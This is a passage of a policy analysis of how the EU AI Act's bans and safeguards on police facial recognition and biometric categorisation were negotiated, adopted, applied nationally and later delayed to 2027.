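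If police have footage of a station from before a religiously motivated attack, then on the narrower reading they cannot use software to find everyone whose face supposedly reveals a particular religion. They can search for a man with grey hair and a scar on his cheek. They can also search for people wearing a certain badge, scarf or cross without breaching this ban, because the Commission does not count sorting by clothes and accessories as biometric categorisation. France therefore seems to have got what its note asked for without an exception, and Article 5(1)(g) does not limit such searches to extremists.

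A system that claims to detect someone's race from their voice is illegal, but the Commission considers systems that sort people by skin colour legal. Police can therefore still come close to searching by race if they filter images by skin colour.

On the evidence so far, Parliament won more than Investigate Europe suggests, but less than the December 2023 reports implied. EU data protection law also forbids police to discriminate by profiling people based on traits such as race or religion. The AI Act classes any categorisation by sensitive traits that it does not ban as high-risk.

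The dispute over the wording matters little in practice for Danish police. Denmark has an opt-out from EU rules on police and criminal justice, so the bans on categorisation and crime prediction do not bind it in those areas. Ireland has a narrower opt-out, which applies only where the EU rules on the relevant type of police or judicial cooperation do not bind it. Both governments had argued against wider bans in November 2023. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education applies in both countries.

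## From political deal to law in force, December 2023 to December 2026

The negotiators presented the deal as a success for civil rights. In the European Parliament's press release, co-rapporteur Tudorache said it offered "strong safeguards" against abuses of technology by public authorities. Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for Spain, told the press conference that the text had "no loopholes", and Commissioner Breton called the rule on live identification "a full ban" with only three exceptions. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* quoted Artigas and Breton and rejected both claims, arguing that a ban with three exceptions is a guidebook on how to use the technology.

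### What campaigners objected to

The groups that responded in December 2023 did so before a legal text existed. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) acknowledged that the exceptions for live identification were narrower than governments had wanted. It listed the rights impact assessment and a limit on retrospective identification among the "limited gains". But Ella Jakubowska found it hard to be excited about a law that took the EU's first steps towards legalising live facial recognition across the bloc. EDRi also thought it illogical to ban emotion recognition at work and in schools but not in policing and migration, where it expected the most harm.

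Amnesty International's *Bloc's decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act* did not welcome any part of the deal. Amnesty's adviser Mher Hakobyan said its research in New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories had shown that no safeguards can prevent the harm facial recognition does. He also objected that European companies could still export systems that are illegal to use in the EU, such as those for social scoring.

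Access Now's most specific complaint was about the medical and safety exception to the ban on emotion recognition. Companies already sell "aggression detection" systems that label Black men as more aggressive than white men, and Access Now feared that schools and employers could install them on safety grounds.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) had campaigned for two years for the rights impact assessment and was pleased to get it, but doubted it would mean much without criteria. Its main objections were to the national security exemption and to the way the talks had gone. According to ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the presidency pressed Parliament to accept compromises on policing that had never come up in preparatory meetings.

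The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch credited Parliament with several key safeguards. It blamed governments for leaving people unprotected "in situations where they would need it most", in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

EDRi and ECNL warned that nobody had yet defined the "serious" crimes for which police could use retrospective identification. Within two weeks, the word "serious" no longer appeared in the text.

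### The dispute over retrospective identification

Parliament entered the talks wanting a judge to approve each retrospective search, while the Council wanted only to classify the systems as high-risk. In a leaked text published in Henning's *The Member States' Wish List*, the Council added a duty to notify two supervisory authorities when a system came into use. Parliament's press release of 9 December announced a compromise that let police use retrospective identification only in a targeted search for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime.

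Officials held the first of 11 technical meetings on 12 December. IAPP's *AI Act post-agreement technical meetings commence* listed the legal basis for biometric surveillance by governments among the details still to be settled. By 22 December the Council, still under Spain's presidency, had a full draft that no longer included the limit to serious crime.

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who followed the law for her political group as a shadow rapporteur, said this was not what negotiators had agreed. She objected in Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'* that police could now use the technology without court approval. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported that she blamed the Spanish presidency and called its conduct "unspeakable".

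In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member, focused on petty offences. He warned that cities could use recorded footage to drive out homeless people for trespassing, which he said had happened in Como, or to prosecute graffiti sprayers. Jakubowska added that because offences differ between countries, police in Poland might use such footage to investigate abortions.

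The Reclaim Your Face campaign's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* says that Spain's representatives had promised that nothing substantive would change after 8 December. It names France, which was preparing for the Paris Olympics, as reportedly leading the push to weaken the safeguards.

Belgium took over the presidency of the Council of the European Union in January 2024 and defended the text. In the Council's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), it told ambassadors that the annexed articles reflected what the trilogue had agreed. The document's summary of the safeguards on retrospective identification does not mention serious crime.

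It is hard to establish what the negotiators had agreed. EDRi and ECNL do not independently confirm the limit, since ECNL cited Parliament's press release and neither had the text. Bodoky (2024), in *EU*, noted that the Council's announcement had left the limit out. Yet Parliament published the limit straight after the talks, and Hahn had followed the file closely. The negotiators probably agreed on the principle on Friday night without defining a serious crime, which made it easier for governments to remove the word "serious" when officials drafted the article.

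### What the final rule allows

Article 26(10) of the published law requires police who want to search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours of starting. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the data linked to it. The rules on live identification allow police to request authorisation after starting only in emergencies, and within 24 hours.

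Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception probably covers the most common use of the technology. For example, if a camera outside a bar films a stranger punching someone, police can compare his face with their photo database without authorisation, because the recording links him to the assault. Once they know his name, they need authorisation to search a month of recordings from the local station to see where he goes.

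Hahn was therefore right that police can sometimes search without a court's approval, but the final rule requires authorisation for many searches. This can come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. The article does not require the administrative authority to be independent, although the rule on live identification does. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) warned that in some countries a police body can grant administrative authorisations.

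Breyer was right that the Act sets no minimum seriousness for the offence. Trespassing and graffiti qualify wherever they are criminal offences. Police must limit each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and searches should be targeted to particular people, places and times, according to the February 2024 version of the preamble reproduced in Holistic AI (2024). A judge could well refuse to approve a search of a month of station footage in a graffiti case. But nobody reviews an initial identification in advance, so the police apply these limits themselves at that stage.

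He warns that governments could put any public space under permanent live surveillance, because more than 6,000 people are wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed crimes. This warning is less convincing, since each authorisation is limited in time and place.

The article also forbids police to use retrospective identification in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a missing person or a genuine threat of a crime, which need only be foreseeable. Reclaim Your Face thought this vague link would be enough to justify searching footage of public spaces. It could matter at demonstrations, where police can often argue that they foresee an offence.

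Citing an interview with netzpolitik.org, Bodoky reported that Hahn also worried footage might count as retrospective after only a few minutes. The final law partly deals with this by returning to the Commission's approach and counting identification after "limited short delays" as live. Under the preamble, retrospective searches should also use a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. Neither passage defines a short delay in minutes.

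After a search, police must record the use in the case file. They must also report their use to the supervisory authorities every year, leaving out sensitive operational details. As with live identification, a match alone is not enough for a decision with adverse legal effects.

### Adoption in 2024

France, Germany and Italy declined to endorse the deal before Christmas because they had not seen the final text, according to Cunningham in *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*. France and Germany had reservations mainly about the rules for powerful general-purpose models. *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, from Agence Europe, reported that Germany agreed to support the deal on 30 January 2024, when the liberal FDP dropped its objections. France followed after securing protection for business secrets and regular updates to the threshold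 at which the strictest rules apply to models.

The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Austria had come closest to the campaigners' position. Its government said the exceptions for live identification were "too far-reaching" and did not match its understanding of a proportionate interference with fundamental rights, but it did not block the law.

After the vote, the Commission reminded governments that they could adopt stricter rules on facial recognition, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* also reported a warning from Douwe Korff, a professor of international law at London Metropolitan University. He thought police might use live identification without a rights impact assessment or registration, under the Act's provisions for testing new systems in real conditions.

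Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. On the same day, AlgorithmWatch and 16 other organisations asked the German government to use its freedom to go further and ban biometric mass surveillance altogether. *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* (Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi, 2024) based the appeal on the coalition agreement that Die Linke had raised with the government in 2023. The Council gave final approval in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

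### National laws and police use

EDRi wrote in its May 2024 guide that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public. Germany, where campaigners had hoped for a full ban, was among the first to do so. The state of Hesse amended its public security law, with the votes of the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, to permit facial recognition using AI. Police began using it around Frankfurt's main station in the summer of 2025. A paper in the Bundestag described this as the country's first regular use of automated remote identification and as a "Dammbruch", the bursting of a dam. It also cited interior ministers' plans for facial recognition in football stadiums.

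The Austrian newspaper Kurier asked whether the Hessian law complied with EU law. It described software that raises an alarm when someone behaves conspicuously, after which officers may start facial recognition. If the system works like that, it is hard to reconcile with the Act, because someone who merely behaves oddly is not yet a specific person police are looking for. A search for a named kidnapping victim at the same station would be much easier to defend.

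In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, and the government used it against that summer's Budapest Pride march. The Act clearly forbids doing this live, because attending a banned march is not on the list of qualifying crimes and does not carry a four-year sentence. If police photograph the marchers and identify them after more than a "short delay", the live ban does not apply, so the legality of later identification under that ban depends on how long a "short delay" lasts. The rule on retrospective use did not yet apply, but it would offer some protection because it requires a link to a criminal offence, and Hungarian law treats attendance as a minor infraction.

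Czech police had been running a facial recognition system at an airport since 2018, before the Act. Reclaim Your Face considers the system unlawful in *On the ground*. The interior ministry has drafted a law to keep it running, which would let a court authorise searches for "predefined categories of persons" instead of individuals. The first draft was not limited to the airport, and the ministry narrowed it only after comments from civil society. A court order covering a category would formally meet the Act's authorisation requirement, but the judge could not assess whether scanning for each person in that category was necessary.

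Germany has also been considering wider retrospective powers. A federal security package, on which AlgorithmWatch (2026) commented in April 2026, would let police and criminal investigators compare a face with publicly available images online. They could use this to identify or find witnesses as well as suspects. The asylum office could use it to identify people without a valid passport.

The package shows the gaps in Article 26(10). The article requires authorisation for searches for suspects and convicted people, but its wording may not require it for witnesses. Its limits apply to police but not to an asylum office. The ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping may be a bigger obstacle to the package, because software that compares one face with the whole internet would ordinarily need such a database.

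### Enforcement and the 2026 review

Accounts of when enforcement began differ because the relevant parts of the Act took effect at different times. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The chapter on penalties followed on 2 August 2025, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The chapter on market surveillance, which contains the right to complain to a national authority, applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. EDRi had expected people to be able to use that right in 2025.

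People could still invoke the bans in national courts during the first months, because an EU regulation applies directly. Even now, a police force that breaks a ban might not be fined, because each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

The Act also requires the Commission to keep the bans under review. In its May 2026 review, most of the governments it consulted saw no need to change the bans. This is weak evidence that the bans work well, since many of those governments had fought to keep them narrow.

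### The delay to the retrospective safeguards

Two months later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. Because Article 26 is in Section 3, the delay covers all of Article 26(10), including the authorisation requirement and the ban on untargeted searches. The conditions for live identification are in Article 5 and remain in force.

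The lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the authorities they needed. These delays are a good reason to give manufacturers more time to test their products, but they do little to justify postponing Article 26(10), because police do not need a technical standard to ask a judge for permission.

Article 26(10) lets countries pass stricter laws on retrospective identification, but unlike the rules on live identification, it does not make police wait for a national law. It therefore does not support the argument in EDRi's guide that retrospective identification would in effect be banned until each country updated its laws to meet the Act's conditions. Until December 2027, police can search recordings under their existing powers, subject to national constitutions and EU data protection law, which allows them to process biometric data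 only where strictly necessary.

Some forces may have even longer to comply. The high-risk rules apply to a system already in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amending regulation also extends this grace period to further units of the same type and model, so a force could buy an older product in 2028 and use it for two years without the new duties. The Belgian presidency thought in 2024 that systems were very unlikely to go four years without a substantial modification. How long a force has will depend largely on whether supervisors treat a new version of the face-matching software as a significant change.
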